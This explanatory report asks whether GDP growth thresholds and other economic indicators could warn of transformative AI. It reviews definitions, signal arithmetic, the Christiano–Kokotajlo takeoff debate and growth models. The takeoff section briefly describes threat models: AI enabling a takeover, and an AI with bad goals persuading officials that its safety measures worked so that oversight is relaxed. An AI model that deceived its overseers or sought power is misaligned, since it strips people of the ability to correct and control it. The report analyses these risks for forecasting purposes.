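# Economic indicators as early warnings of transformative AI

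## What transformative AI means and what an early warning must do

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes the economy at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Economic indicators are statistics that describe how an economy is doing, such as output, productivity, wages, investment and interest rates. Economists have used some of them since the 1930s to spot recessions, and researchers now ask whether people could use similar data to foresee a far larger change early enough to prepare. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity*, a public web page updated monthly, covers twelve series for roughly this purpose. How well this can work depends on what the warning is meant to detect, and writers do not all define "transformative" the same way.

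### What counts as transformative

Most later writers start from Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*: AI that brings about a transition "comparable to (or more significant than)" the agricultural or industrial revolution. Karnofsky was setting priorities at Open Philanthropy, a funder of work on AI risk that now goes by Coefficient Giving, and wanted a term for AI with enormous consequences that need not resemble a human mind. "Comparable" leaves a lot of room, so the same post has a more detailed version. Any one of these would satisfy it:

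- AI that could do everything human scientists do in developing some other technology, where that technology then drives the transition.
- AI that could do the work behind most of the full-time jobs of 2016, or behind more than half of world wages, unaided and at about the cost of human workers.
- Surveillance, autonomous weapons or some other technology made of AI that drives the transition itself.

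Only the item about jobs directly concerns the economy, and even that describes what AI could do, whether or not employers have started using it.

People tend to underestimate how large a change "transformative AI" refers to. In *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, Muehlhauser complains that readers take the term to mean a "fourth industrial revolution", a phrase that usually denotes something much smaller. He responds with six measures of human well-being and power across recorded history, which show a far larger change after the original Industrial Revolution than from the Black Death, both world wars or the so-called second and third industrial revolutions. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019) draw a related distinction in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*. General-purpose technologies such as electricity and the steam engine spread through most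 of the economy and prompt further inventions. AI could be one of these technologies and still fall well short of an Industrial Revolution. This makes an early warning harder to design, since an ordinary general-purpose technology would also raise investment and productivity.

Ajeya Cotra, also then at Open Philanthropy, quantified the idea. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson, 2021) reports Cotra's definition as AI that drives growth in gross world product (GWP, the value of everything the world produces in a year) to about 20–30% a year, roughly ten times the present rate. The factor of ten comes from the Industrial Revolution, over which world growth rose from very roughly 0.1% a year to 1%. The world economy doubles in about 23 years at 3% annual growth, but in under four years at 20%. Davidson calls growth above 30% a year "explosive growth".

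Transformative AI can also be defined in terms of productivity. According to Wladawsky-Berger (2025), *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI* (Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, 2025) uses the term for AI that raises the growth of total factor productivity (explained below) to at least three to five times its historical average.

Cotra's number makes the concept much easier to use, but if "transformative" means 25% growth, then growth at that rate is the event itself, and at most the early part of the rise can warn of the rest. Under Karnofsky's definition, growth is one of several effects, and it could come late or, if the transformation comes through weapons, hardly at all.

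### The measures

A small hypothetical country produces $100 billion of goods and services in year one. Its people work 2 billion hours, and employers pay them $60 billion. In year two, output is $103 billion at unchanged prices, hours are up 1%, the stock of machines and buildings is up 2%, and pay is $61 billion.

| Measure | Definition | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Gross domestic product (GDP) | Value of the final goods and services a country produces in a year, after removing inflation | $100 billion, then $103 billion: growth of 3% |
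| Labour productivity | Output per hour worked | $50.00 an hour, then $50.99: growth of 2% |
| Total factor productivity (TFP) | The part of output growth that more labour and more capital do not explain | 3% − 0.6% − 0.8% = 1.6% |
| Labour share | Fraction of income that goes to workers | 60%, then 59.2% |
| Capital share | Fraction of income that goes to owners of capital | 40%, then 40.8% |

To calculate TFP growth, economists weight the growth of each input by its share of income and subtract the total from output growth. Hours grew 1% and labour receives 60% of income, so extra labour accounts for 0.6 points of growth. Capital grew 2% and receives 40%, so it accounts for another 0.8. The remaining 1.6 points are TFP growth, which includes better technology, better management and a fair amount of measurement error. A falling labour share doesn't necessarily mean that pay is falling. In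 the example, average pay rose from $30.00 to $30.20 an hour, but the labour share fell because output per hour rose faster than pay.

Three other terms recur in this report. An annualised rate is how much something would grow in a year if it kept growing at the same quarterly pace, so 1% in a quarter becomes about 4.1%. Capital expenditure is company spending on long-lived assets, such as data centres, but not on running costs such as electricity. The real interest rate is the interest rate minus expected inflation, so a bond that pays 5% when people expect 3% inflation has a real rate of 2%.

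### Leading, coincident and lagging

Economists sort indicators by when they turn relative to the economy. Leading indicators, such as housing permits, new orders and stock prices, tend to turn before it. Coincident indicators, such as employment and production, turn with it. Lagging indicators, such as the average length of unemployment, turn after it and help confirm the change. The standard US guide is the *Business Cycle Indicators Handbook* (2001) from the Conference Board, a business research group that has maintained the official indexes since the mid-1990s.

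The labels "leading", "coincident" and "lagging" describe a series' timing relative to a particular event. Stock prices lead recessions, but they may not lead transformative AI. The Conference Board's handbook sets six tests for a series: it must track the business cycle, keep consistent timing, make economic sense, rest on reliable data, move smoothly from month to month, and be published promptly. Few series pass when the Conference Board applies the tests strictly, and none passes perfectly. Every quarterly series, including GDP, fails on promptness. The test of consistent timing is meaningless for transformative AI, because history offers only one or two comparable events, and neither has monthly statistics.

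The Stanford researchers chose direct measures of economic impact over "more leading, speculative indicators", arguing that a real transformation must eventually appear in the direct measures. They do, however, include long-term real interest rates, which depend partly on what investors expect. Their choice should lead to few mistakes but late warnings. Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal (2024), in *The Economics of Transformative AI*, an earlier draft of their agenda, see financial markets as a possible source of early signals because prices reflect expectations. They also doubt that a single reading in any one series would mark the threshold for transformative AI.

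### Three requirements

A useful warning comes early enough to act on. It seldom sounds when nothing is coming, and it seldom stays silent when something is.

Economists who study banking crises have thought hardest about how early a warning should come. In *Improving EWIs for banking crises*, a draft from the Bank for International Settlements (which serves the world's central banks), Drehmann and Juselius (2012) want a signal at least a year before a crisis, and preferably a year and a half to two years. Officials need that time because data arrive late, they like to watch a trend before they act, and banks get a year to comply with a demand for more capital. Drehmann and Juselius also set an upper limit of about five years, because if the alarm comes too early, critics point to the continuing boom and the policy loses support. They want the signal to be steady as well, since officials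 can do little with one that flips back and forth. In the published version, *Evaluating early warning indicators of banking crises* (2013), the best long-range indicator was the credit-to-GDP gap, which measures how far lending has risen above its trend. Closer to a crisis, the best was the share of income that borrowers spend on servicing debt.

Nobody knows the equivalent of "a year and a half" for AI, and it depends on the response. A finance ministry can commission a study in weeks, but a new system of taxation or an international agreement takes years.

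Even recession warnings are often false alarms. An old rule of thumb treats three straight monthly falls in the Conference Board's leading index as a recession warning. The handbook lists thirteen such declines between 1959 and 1999, though the accompanying text gives twelve. Four were false alarms, and two more, in 1973 and 1990, began in the month the economy peaked, so they gave little warning. A stricter rule reduces false alarms but misses more recessions. Requiring four months of decline cuts the false alarms to two, but then only three of the six recessions had any signal.

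Recession indicators have not obviously improved. The Conference Board's Leading Economic Index signalled a recession in September 2025, according to *Leading Economic Index® (LEI) for the US Declined in March* (2026). But the Conference Board's *Leading Economic Index® (LEI) for the US Declined in Both October and November* (2026) reported that US output grew at an annualised 4.4% that quarter. By November 2026 the organisation expected growth of 2.3% for the year, according to Boursorama's *USA : les indicateurs avancés du Conference Board en repli en octobre* (2026). The yield curve did no better. A recession normally follows when long-term interest rates fall below short-term ones, and NBC Los Angeles could find only one earlier exception, in the mid-1960s. Rates inverted in 2022, and two years later there was still no recession.

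### What a signal is worth

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows how the two kinds of error combine. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance that transformative AI is near (within five years, say) is 10%, and that some signal appears in 60% of the cases where it is near and 20% of the cases where it is not.

In 100 such situations, transformative AI is near in 10, and the signal appears in 6 of those. It also appears in 18 of the other 90. Of the 24 signals, 6 are correct, so the probability that transformative AI is near after a signal is 6/24, or 25%. Multiplying the initial odds of 1:9 by the likelihood ratio of 3 (60% divided by 20%) gives the same answer, as odds of 3:9.

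The signal fails to appear in 4 of the 10 cases and in 72 of the 90, so if it doesn't appear, the probability falls to 4/76, or about 5%. The signal's appearance more than doubles the probability, and its absence roughly halves it. Neither result gives certainty, and even after the signal appears, the odds are still three to one against.

The value of such a signal depends on what precautions cost. A precaution that helps only if transformative AI is near is worth taking when its cost is below the probability that transformative AI is near times the harm the precaution would prevent. The signal therefore changes the decision only for precautions that cost between about 5% and 25% of that harm. A precaution that costs 2% of the harm is worth taking whatever the signal shows, and one that costs 40% is not worth taking in either case.

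The 20% false-alarm rate is plausible. For each of its series, the Stanford team simulates what the data would look like if the underlying trend had been flat since 2010, and counts the latest one-year average as at least "mild" evidence of transformation if it is higher than 80% of the simulations. If nothing has changed, each series therefore gives a false positive about one time in five, and we should expect two or three among twelve series. The rate is probably higher for some series, because a measure that was already climbing for decades before modern AI will count as evidence just by continuing to climb. The team did this on purpose because it regards a persistent trend as informative.

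Several signals together can provide stronger evidence than one. A second signal with a likelihood ratio of 3 would raise the probability from 25% to 50%, provided that its errors are independent of the earlier signal's. That condition is hard to meet with economic data. Share prices, chip orders and data-centre construction all rise in an investment boom, whether or not the investors are right, so they should not be counted as three independent signals.

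The harder problem is estimating the 60% and the 20%. Drehmann and Juselius could estimate theirs from 25 banking crises in 27 economies, but there is no such sample for transformative AI. Anyone who proposes an indicator has to argue for its hit rate from growth theory or looser historical parallels, and two reasonable people can easily arrive at likelihood ratios of 1.2 and 5 for the same series.

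### Who wants the warning, and of what

Governments are the obvious audience for an early warning. In July 2026 more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including sixteen Nobel laureates, signed a call to prepare for an economic transformation larger and much faster than the Industrial Revolution. In Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026), which announced the call, Korinek argues that "waiting for certainty means arriving too late". His argument supports acting on weak signals and accepting false alarms. However, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), which lists indicators for decision-makers, advises against treating them as trip wires that set off a response automatically. The arithmetic above supports this advice, because a policy that started automatically at the 25% signal would start needlessly three times in four.

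Central banks and financial regulators have a different event in mind, a slump caused by rapid AI adoption. In the stress test described in *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (2026), AI pushes down wages, workers spend less, and the strain reaches payments companies and even the safer kinds of mortgage. The paper pairs each of its eleven predictions with a data source and a result that would refute it. GDP is a poor guide to this danger because higher productivity can offset the lost spending in the measured total. A regulator who watched only output could miss the whole slump, but wages in the occupations most exposed to AI might show it starting.

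Researchers and funders concerned with AI safety worry mainly about loss of control, meaning AI systems that people can no longer correct or stop. Davidson wrote his report because Open Philanthropy wanted a working timeline to help it divide money between AI risk and other causes. For this group the deadline is the point of no return, after which people can no longer do much to reduce the risk, and that point need not come after AI's effects appear in GDP figures. According to a footnote in Open Philanthropy's article on the meaning of "transformative AI", the eventual impact of the Industrial Revolution may have been all but guaranteed by 1810, when most of it had yet to happen. If AI follows that pattern, an indicator could give economists years of notice of rapid growth and still be too late for the people trying to keep AI under control.

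## Growth-rate thresholds and whether they would be crossed too late

The simplest economic warning of transformative AI would be a growth-rate threshold. If output grew faster than the threshold, governments and AI companies would take precautions. Several writers have given growth figures, although none set out to design a warning. Others doubt that any figure would help, because the point of no return might pass while growth still looked ordinary. Kokotajlo (2020) argues this at length in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*. Christiano, the AI safety researcher whose growth test Kokotajlo criticises, expects the economy to change visibly before that point.

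### What each threshold was for

Cotra chose the tenfold acceleration in world growth to make the definition of transformative AI precise enough to forecast. Kokotajlo quotes a wording in which the software causes this acceleration provided that people use it wherever doing so would be profitable. That condition matters a lot for an alarm, because AI can meet Cotra's definition while measured growth stays at 3% if companies are slow to adopt it or regulators forbid them to.

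In a 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, Davidson set the threshold for "explosive growth" at 30% a year to check Cotra's forecasts, which put the chance of transformative AI at about 50% by 2050 and 80% by 2100. If there were strong economic reasons to expect roughly 3% growth for the rest of the century, those probabilities would have to be much lower. Davidson looked for such reasons and did not find them. He concluded that explosive growth by 2100 is plausible but far from certain, and that stagnation is also plausible.

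In *Arguments about fast takeoff* (2018), Christiano tried to clarify a disagreement about "takeoff", the transition from AI having little influence on the world to having overwhelming influence. He calls a takeoff slow if the world economy doubles over a complete four-year interval before any one-year doubling begins. "Slow" is relative, since doubling in four years takes average growth of 19% a year, about six times the usual rate.

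By this standard, nearly all of recorded history counts as slow, including the Industrial Revolution. For AI Impacts, a research group, Kokotajlo looked for any doubling of world output that was not preceded by one taking at most four times as long. The only cases were before 3000 BC, a period for which records are sparse, and one of them was around the beginning of farming.

An economy's doubling time is the logarithm of 2 divided by the logarithm of one plus its growth rate. *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth* (Davidson, 2021) rounds this to 20–30 years for 3% growth and 2–3 years for 30%.

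| Growth a year | Doubling time | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 23.4 years | Average world growth since 1900 |
| 9% | 8.0 years | What Kokotajlo means by "noticeably" faster growth |
| 19% | 4.0 years | Christiano's slow takeoff |
| 20–30% | 3.8 to 2.6 years | Cotra's transformative AI |
| 30% | 2.6 years | Davidson's explosive growth |
| 100% | 1 year | The event that Christiano's four-year doubling should precede |

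### Roodman's extrapolation

Roodman, a colleague of Cotra and Davidson, extrapolated the long-run record of gross world product in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020). The estimates run from $1.6 billion in 10,000 BCE to $73.6 trillion in 2019, in 1990 dollars. On average, the world economy grew faster as it became larger. A curve with that property fits the record well, but it reaches infinite output at a finite date. Roodman added random shocks to the model, hoping to remove this absurdity, but the model still reached infinite output, with a median date of 2047 and a 95% range of 16 years either way.

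Roodman (2026), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, keeps the median of 2047. He presents this forecast as an outside view, based on the historical record alone, to weigh against the more usual reasoning that growth will settle at 2.5% or less as populations stop growing and poor countries catch up. He takes the result as a hint that the world economy may be less stable than the past two centuries suggest.

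I would put little weight on the date.

 

The smooth version of the curve puts output at $500 trillion in 2037 and $30.7 quadrillion in 2046. Growth on this curve is inversely proportional to the number of years left before 2047, and the two figures imply a rate of about 180% divided by that number. For 2026, that is about 9%, three times the long-run average. Roodman had already noted in 2020 that output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was higher than the model predicted from earlier history, and that output since 1990 was lower.

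An earlier extrapolation of this kind failed. In 1960 the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted the same kind of curve to world population and, evidently as a joke, predicted that it would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. That date has passed, and population growth has halved since its peak of 2.1% a year in 1968.

### How much notice a growth alarm would give

Suppose the world's economic growth rate starts at 3% a year and doubles every year, to 6%, 12% and 24%. It passes 5% after about nine months and 30%, the threshold for explosive growth, after about three years and four months. An alarm set at 5% would therefore give about 2.6 years of warning.

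The growth rate must double log₂(30/5) = 2.58 times to rise from 5% to 30%, so the warning time is 2.58 times the doubling time. If the rate doubles every three months, the warning time is about eight months.

Publication delays then use up part of the eight months. If growth crosses 5% in the middle of a quarter, the quarter ends six weeks later and the first US estimate of its output appears about a month after that, which leaves about five months. An alarm based on annual world figures would usually sound after growth had passed 30%.

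Lowering the threshold from 5% to 4% adds only a month of notice in the fast case, and it makes false alarms more common because economies often grow quickly for a while after a slump. When Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) discussed a possible bet, Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk, wanted to exclude a rebound from a pandemic year even with a threshold of 10%. The amount of notice depends far more on how quickly growth accelerates than on the threshold. On Roodman's smooth curve, growth would take about 30 years to rise from 5% to 30%.

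The same arithmetic shows that a modest change in how quickly the growth rate doubles can move a path from "slow" to "fast" in Christiano's test. If the growth rate starts at 3% and doubles every year, the first one-year doubling of output begins after four years, about a month before the first four-year doubling finishes, so the path narrowly fails to count as "slow". If the growth rate doubles every two years, the path easily counts as "slow". If it doubles every three months, the first one-year doubling of output begins after about six months, when growth is only about 13%.

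*A slow takeoff might still look fast* explains this acceleration by dividing the economy into a part that AI drives and a part that everything else drives. If the AI part grows much faster, it hardly affects the total until it is nearly as large as the rest. Christiano gives a numerical example in a comment on the post. He assumes that AI is a perfect substitute for people, so that total output is human output plus AI output, and that AI output triples every year. In the table, human output stays at 100 for simplicity.

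| Year | AI output | Total output | Growth over the previous year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2 | 101.2 | 0.8% |
| 1 | 3.7 | 103.7 | 2.4% |
| 2 | 11.1 | 111.1 | 7.1% |
| 3 | 33.3 | 133.3 | 20% |
| 4 | 100 | 200 | 50% |
| 5 | 300 | 400 | 100% |

Including the ordinary 3% or so from the rest of the economy, growth crosses the 5% warning threshold in year 1. It passes 30% between years 3 and 4, so the threshold again gives two or three years' warning. In year 0, AI adds less than one point of growth, which would be hard to tell from an ordinary good year.

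Christiano thought that AI output was growing faster than threefold a year, which would mean less notice. But people and AI may complement each other, producing more together than the sum of what each would produce alone, which would spread the acceleration over more years. One person who replied to Christiano in the thread thinks complementarity is low enough to ignore and considers this a crux. Christiano had given a 30% chance that takeoff would be fast by the four-year test. In the comment he raised it to 40–50%, with most of that probability on cases close to the line.

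In a second, later report for Open Philanthropy, Davidson considered measuring takeoff by the time growth takes to rise from 5% to 30%. Growth is easy to measure, but he decided against this measure because bottlenecks could delay the effect on GDP for a long time while AI capabilities exploded. He instead measured capabilities, using the time from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, to AI that could automate all of them. AI at the 20% mark could add about $10 trillion a year to a world economy of about $100 trillion.

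Davidson's median estimate for that interval was three years, and his simulations gave a 10% chance that it would last less than about ten months and a 10% chance that it would last more than twelve years. He thinks that by the end of the interval, AI could very likely disempower humanity if it "wanted" to. His definition of "readily" allows companies up to a year to reorganise their work around AI, and his model leaves out other lags in deployment. People watching GDP could therefore have two years or less of warning in a typical three-year takeoff.

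### Why growth might come after the point of no return

Kokotajlo argues that fusion power, space mining and other candidates are unlikely to speed up the world economy in the next twenty years, so if growth does accelerate, the cause will be AI. The acceleration would follow the relevant AI capabilities after some delay. The point of no return would also follow from AI capabilities, but perhaps from different ones and after a different delay. Kokotajlo compares using GDP to predict AI with using global temperature to predict how much fossil fuel people will burn. He says that anyone who expects growth to accelerate at about the same time as the point of no return has to show that both the capabilities and the delays are similar.

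This part of the argument seems right to me, but it only shows that the dates could be far apart.

 

Kokotajlo acknowledges that faster growth could just as well come before the point of no return. His argument for the opposite order depends on particular routes to that point, and he lists eight, plus a ninth category for routes nobody has thought of.

AI could enable a political or military takeover before it speeds up economic growth. New AI capabilities tend to appear first in very expensive systems. Speeding up the whole economy probably requires AI that is cheaper than human workers, but a single system that costs a million dollars a day to run could be worth it to a political faction. Takeovers can also be quick, as when Cortés conquered Mexico in two years. An AI system with bad goals might not need to take over. It might only need to persuade officials that its safety measures had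 worked and that the people asking for more were paranoid, and many respected humans would probably agree.

In something like a cold war between superpowers, governments might also hoard most of the best AI research, which would keep it from accelerating growth. GDP would then be a poor guide to AI progress, but other indicators might do better, because a government that hoards AI still has to buy chips and electricity.

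The third is slow deployment. Accelerating the world economy means designing new products and robots, testing them, building factories and competing with established firms, all of which could take years. In one of Kokotajlo's scenarios, inventions that could have raised growth are still spreading when much more powerful AI arrives, and world growth jumps from 3% to 300% a year with no period of 30% growth in between.

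Yudkowsky attributes most of the delay to regulation. In his exchange with Christiano, he says that people can already design a vaccine in a day and that the rest of the time goes to approval. He suggests that a company about to end the world with AI might also be able to build a true self-driving car, but that the world would end a few years before regulators would have approved it. He expects world output to stay on trend until the world ends.

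In the Center on Long-Term Risk's version of *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds*, Kokotajlo answers the objection that AI has many more ways to be useful than to cause a catastrophe, so some extra growth should come first. He argues that AI has to automate an unusually large share of human tasks, perhaps 30%, to accelerate world output, and by then it may well have automated enough to make at least one route to catastrophe possible.

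The answer is weaker against a low growth threshold than against a high one. Kokotajlo counts growth as noticeably faster only once it reaches about 9% a year. In the table of AI and human output above, growth reaches the 5% threshold when AI produces about 4% as much as people do, far below 30%. But the table assumes that companies use AI as soon as it is capable, and in the slow-deployment route they don't.

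### The European conquests

Kokotajlo uses the European empires as a historical precedent. By 1700, European powers directly ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, and their ships and forts dominated the oceans. Kokotajlo thinks people outside the West could by then do little to change who would dominate the world, although the trend in world output still looked much as it had since antiquity. The Industrial Revolution is usually dated from 1760, and world growth picked up strongly only around 1850. He warns against relying on the analogy, partly because it isn't clear what in that history corresponds to losing control of AI.

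Christiano objected to the precedent because growth was already unusual by 1700, and Kokotajlo takes the objection seriously. Before 1800 most people lived close to subsistence, so population is a fair stand-in for output. Britain's population grew by about 0.14% a year between 1000 and 1500 and by 0.39% a year over the next two centuries. World population growth doubled over the same periods, from 0.09% to 0.18%. Even 0.14% was fast for the time. At that rate, world output would have grown about 4,000-fold between 5000 BC and AD 1000, but the usual estimates are nearer 50-fold.

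The run-up to 1700, compressed into modern timescales, would look something like US output doubling in 15 years (about 4.7% growth a year) and then again in seven (about 10%). Kokotajlo replied that economists could still have attributed this to catch-up growth and noise until about the fifth year of the second doubling. He also conceded that the precedent supported his case less than he had thought.

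The exchange is mostly an argument for looking for early warnings in the most technologically advanced countries, whose output Kokotajlo agrees is a better measure than world totals. World totals combine a few fast-growing countries with many that are not changing. Good British statistics in 1700 would have given an observer some warning, but far too late for much of the Americas.

### Why Christiano expects the economy to move first

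In *Arguments about fast takeoff*, Christiano argues that a worse version of something is easier to build, and that a somewhat worse version of very powerful AI would have nearly as large an impact. The worse version should therefore arrive first and change the world before the better one exists. He thinks the history of technology mostly fits this pattern, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception.

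Christiano thinks the best counterargument is the comparison between humans and chimpanzees. Their brains are similar, but humans have transformed the planet and chimpanzees haven't. He replies that evolution did not select chimpanzees for usefulness, whereas AI companies will try to make every version of their systems as useful as possible.

Competition supports the same conclusion. In his 2021 exchange with Yudkowsky, Christiano expects companies to be investing trillions of dollars in AI by the time it becomes dangerous, so no single project could easily leap ahead of the rest. If some system could improve itself explosively in a day, an earlier one could have done it in a month and would have taken off first.

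Yudkowsky answers with the example of the first nuclear reactor. An almost-critical pile existed only about an hour before the critical one, and it did nothing useful. He also points out that a year before Bitcoin, no cryptocurrency with 95% of its ideas was handling a tenth of its transactions.

Christiano told Kokotajlo that AI products will have far shorter development cycles than past products, so companies could speed up the economy in the months or years before much better versions appear. Kokotajlo found Christiano's examples helpful but wasn't persuaded. Another reader, Barnett, argued against Christiano's view, noting that economists have found that a new general-purpose technology can lower output at first, while firms pay to reorganise around it.

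Yudkowsky and Christiano tried to turn their disagreement into bets and mostly failed. Christiano, the leading defender of growth as a warning sign, proposed betting that the world economy would grow 10% in a single year before any catastrophe. He thought this very likely, but added that it "might be too late to be helpful". He also recognized that Yudkowsky could not win such a bet until the catastrophe had happened. On Yudkowsky's view, ordinary growth gives no indication of how close the danger is.

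### Capabilities and growth in 2026

By late 2026, AI systems had proved famous open theorems and passed hard cyber-security tests, while US growth stayed within its usual range. The Conference Board forecast 2.3% growth for the year, far from any of the thresholds.

If a one-year doubling of world output began in January 2030, the takeoff would be slow under Christiano's test only if output had already doubled over a four-year period, which must have begun by January 2026. If output grows by about 3% in 2026, it would have to grow by about 25% a year from 2027 to 2029 to double in time. Someone who thinks this unlikely but still expects explosive growth by 2030 is predicting a fast takeoff, in which GDP gives little warning.

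Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (November 2026) argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on changes in people and organisations than on AI capabilities. On this view, growth is ordinary despite AI's capabilities because the economy is changing slowly, and GDP measures that correctly.

Alternatively, the indicator may be late. Kokotajlo could accept nearly everything Kapoor and colleagues say about the economy, because slow deployment is one of the ways he thinks a point of no return could come before growth. The two readings therefore predict similar GDP figures for the next few years, but they differ on whether dangerous uses of AI also have to wait for institutions to change. An attacker can use AI to break into a hospital's network without the approvals, training and new software the hospital needs to use AI itself, which makes the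 cyber-security results more worrying than the theorems.

Ordinary growth is more reassuring if Christiano is broadly right than if Kokotajlo or Yudkowsky is. Suppose, as before, that the chance of transformative AI within five years is 10%, and that world growth would already be above 5% in 2% of the cases where it is not near. If Christiano is broadly right, growth might already be above 5% in 60% of the cases where transformative AI is near, so growth below 5% lowers the probability from 10% to about 4%. If Kokotajlo or Yudkowsky is right, growth might be above 5% in only 10% of those cases, so growth below 5% lowers the probability to about 9%. Someone undecided between the two views would end up at about 7%.

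## What growth models say would change first

If output accelerates only at the last moment, another indicator may give more notice. Growth models are a natural place to look for one, because any model in which output explodes also determines how investment, wages and the split of income change along the way.

### How growth could feed on itself

In most growth models, output depends on labour, capital and ideas. Capital means machines, buildings and software. Ideas are the know-how that makes labour and capital more productive, and any number of people can use the same idea at once.

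For most of history, workers, machines and ideas all grew with output. More output fed more people, who had more ideas, which raised output again. Davidson uses this feedback loop to explain why world growth accelerated over the past 10,000 years. The loop ended when richer families began to have fewer children. Since then, people have turned extra output into machines and research but not into extra workers, and output per person in the leading economies has grown at a fairly constant rate of about 2% a year.

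AI might close the feedback loop again, because people can build AI systems and robots. The review *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023; revised version in the *Annual Review of Economics*, 2026) separates machines that replace workers in production from machines that replace researchers.

A haulage firm with ten lorries and ten drivers gains little from an eleventh lorry. If the lorries drive themselves, the eleventh is worth about as much as the tenth. If the same were true across the whole economy, including the factories that make lorries, machines could produce more machines without waiting for more people, and output would grow in proportion to the stock of machines.

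A technical note from Coefficient Giving gives the growth rate in this case as s × q − δ, where s is the share of output that people reinvest, q is the yearly output from a dollar of machines, and δ is the fraction of machines that wears out each year. If a dollar of machines produces 50 cents of output a year, people reinvest 20% of output, and 5% of machines wear out each year, growth is 0.2 × 0.5 − 0.05 = 5%. That is fast for a rich country but far from explosive. For growth to reach 30%, machines would have to produce $1.75 a year for every dollar they cost, or people would have to reinvest a much larger share of output.

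Full automation of production is not quite enough, because machines also have to be cheap relative to what they make. Trammell and Korinek think they would become cheap, because once labour stops being the bottleneck, most of the reward for invention goes to improving machines. If q keeps rising, the growth rate rises with it.

Research is harder to model because ideas get harder to find. An estimate by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, which Trammell and Korinek use, implies that research effort has to grow by about 3% for technology to advance by 1%. *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) shows that whether growth accelerates depends on how much output rises when capital rises by 1%, and how much technology eventually rises when research effort rises by 1%. If the two increases add up to more than 1%, each round of reinvestment yields proportionally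 more than the last, and growth accelerates until something outside the model stops it.

If machines do the research but people still do most other work, capital keeps its present weight of about 0.33 and research adds 0.32, so the sum is only 0.65. If machines do both, and land and other natural resources have a weight of 0.05, capital's weight rises to 0.95 and the sum is 0.95 + 0.32 = 1.27.

Economy-wide figures therefore suggest that automating research alone would not be enough, but those figures may be wrong for AI. Running many copies of the best researcher could raise the research term to about 0.6, which is still just short. For AI software, Trammell and Korinek report estimates above one, which would be enough even without automating any production. They caution that these estimates ignore any gains AI software has made from progress in other fields, and that research may need data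 that only a growing economy generates.

Even a loop that eventually dies out could start with a burst. If AI software matched the brain's efficiency, the Nvidia chips that existed in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers in the world. The total computing capacity of Nvidia chips has been doubling about every ten months.

Erdil and Besiroglu also describe a route to faster growth that needs no new ideas. They estimate that hardware to match one human worker would cost about $15,000, again assuming brain-like efficiency. At that price, an economy that saved 20% of its output could add digital workers fast enough to grow by more than 30% a year.

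After reviewing nine objections, Erdil and Besiroglu put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at "about even". They take regulation most seriously, though they think governments would have to coordinate worldwide for a long time to block explosive growth, while the cost of training AI kept falling. Other objections concern land and energy, the pace of automation, and people's preference for goods and services that other people provide. They complain that critics who point to bottlenecks seldom calculate how much growth a bottleneck would still allow.

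If land keeps a fixed 5% weight in production, Trammell and Korinek's formula gives steady growth of 20 times the rate of technical progress, so 1% progress produces 20% growth. With capital's present weight of a third, the same progress produces 1.5% growth. The 20% figure depends on land's share of income staying constant. If land and energy are harder to replace than this implies, their share rises and growth eventually slows.

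The even odds are a judgement about which model to believe, and Erdil and Besiroglu acknowledge that they are extrapolating far beyond the conditions in which anyone has tested these models.

### The weak-link problem

The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input replaces another. If labour becomes 1% more expensive relative to machines and firms respond by using 2% more machines per worker, the elasticity is 2. At an elasticity of exactly one, each input's share of spending stays constant when relative prices change. Above one, economists call the inputs gross substitutes, and below one, gross complements. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) states that if capital and labour are gross substitutes, accumulating capital can sustain growth without technology that makes workers more productive, but if they are gross complements, it cannot.

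The same measure applies to tasks. Suppose the economy's tasks fall into two halves, each producing 1 unit, and AI improves only one half. The table shows total output at three elasticities.

| Output of the improved half | Elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 1 | Elasticity 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.33 | 1.41 | 1.46 |
| 10 | 1.82 | 3.16 | 4.33 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 10 | 30.3 |
| Unlimited | 2 | Unlimited | Unlimited |

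At an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, total output is 2 ÷ (1/a + 1/b), where a and b are the outputs of the two halves. If a becomes infinite, 1/a falls to zero and total output is 2b, so output doubles and then stops growing. If the doubling took ten years, it would add about 7% a year for that decade and nothing afterwards.

However, the example keeps the other half's output fixed. In practice, workers whose tasks AI had taken over would look for work in that half. If all of them moved, its output would double too, and total output would quadruple, which is growth of about 15% a year for ten years. In Trammell and Korinek's task model, output also quadruples every time the share of tasks that still needs people halves, assuming an elasticity of 0.5 and plentiful machines. Automating 90% of tasks would then raise output a hundredfold. Weak links therefore hold growth back much less once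 AI has removed most of them.

Some evidence suggests that complements are the normal case. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, Nordhaus (2017) looked at 89 categories of American consumer spending since 1929. The categories whose prices fell fastest tended to lose a little of their share of spending. Nordhaus estimates that such shifts have slowed consumption growth by only about 0.1 percentage points a year.

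Ruan's *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) reports that Jones has recently contrasted an explosive future with one limited by bottlenecks. Jones and Tonetti quantify the bottlenecks. *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* (2026) reports their finding that AI and automation raise output by only about 4% by 2040. Over fifteen years, that is roughly a quarter of a percentage point of growth a year, too small to see in quarterly GDP.

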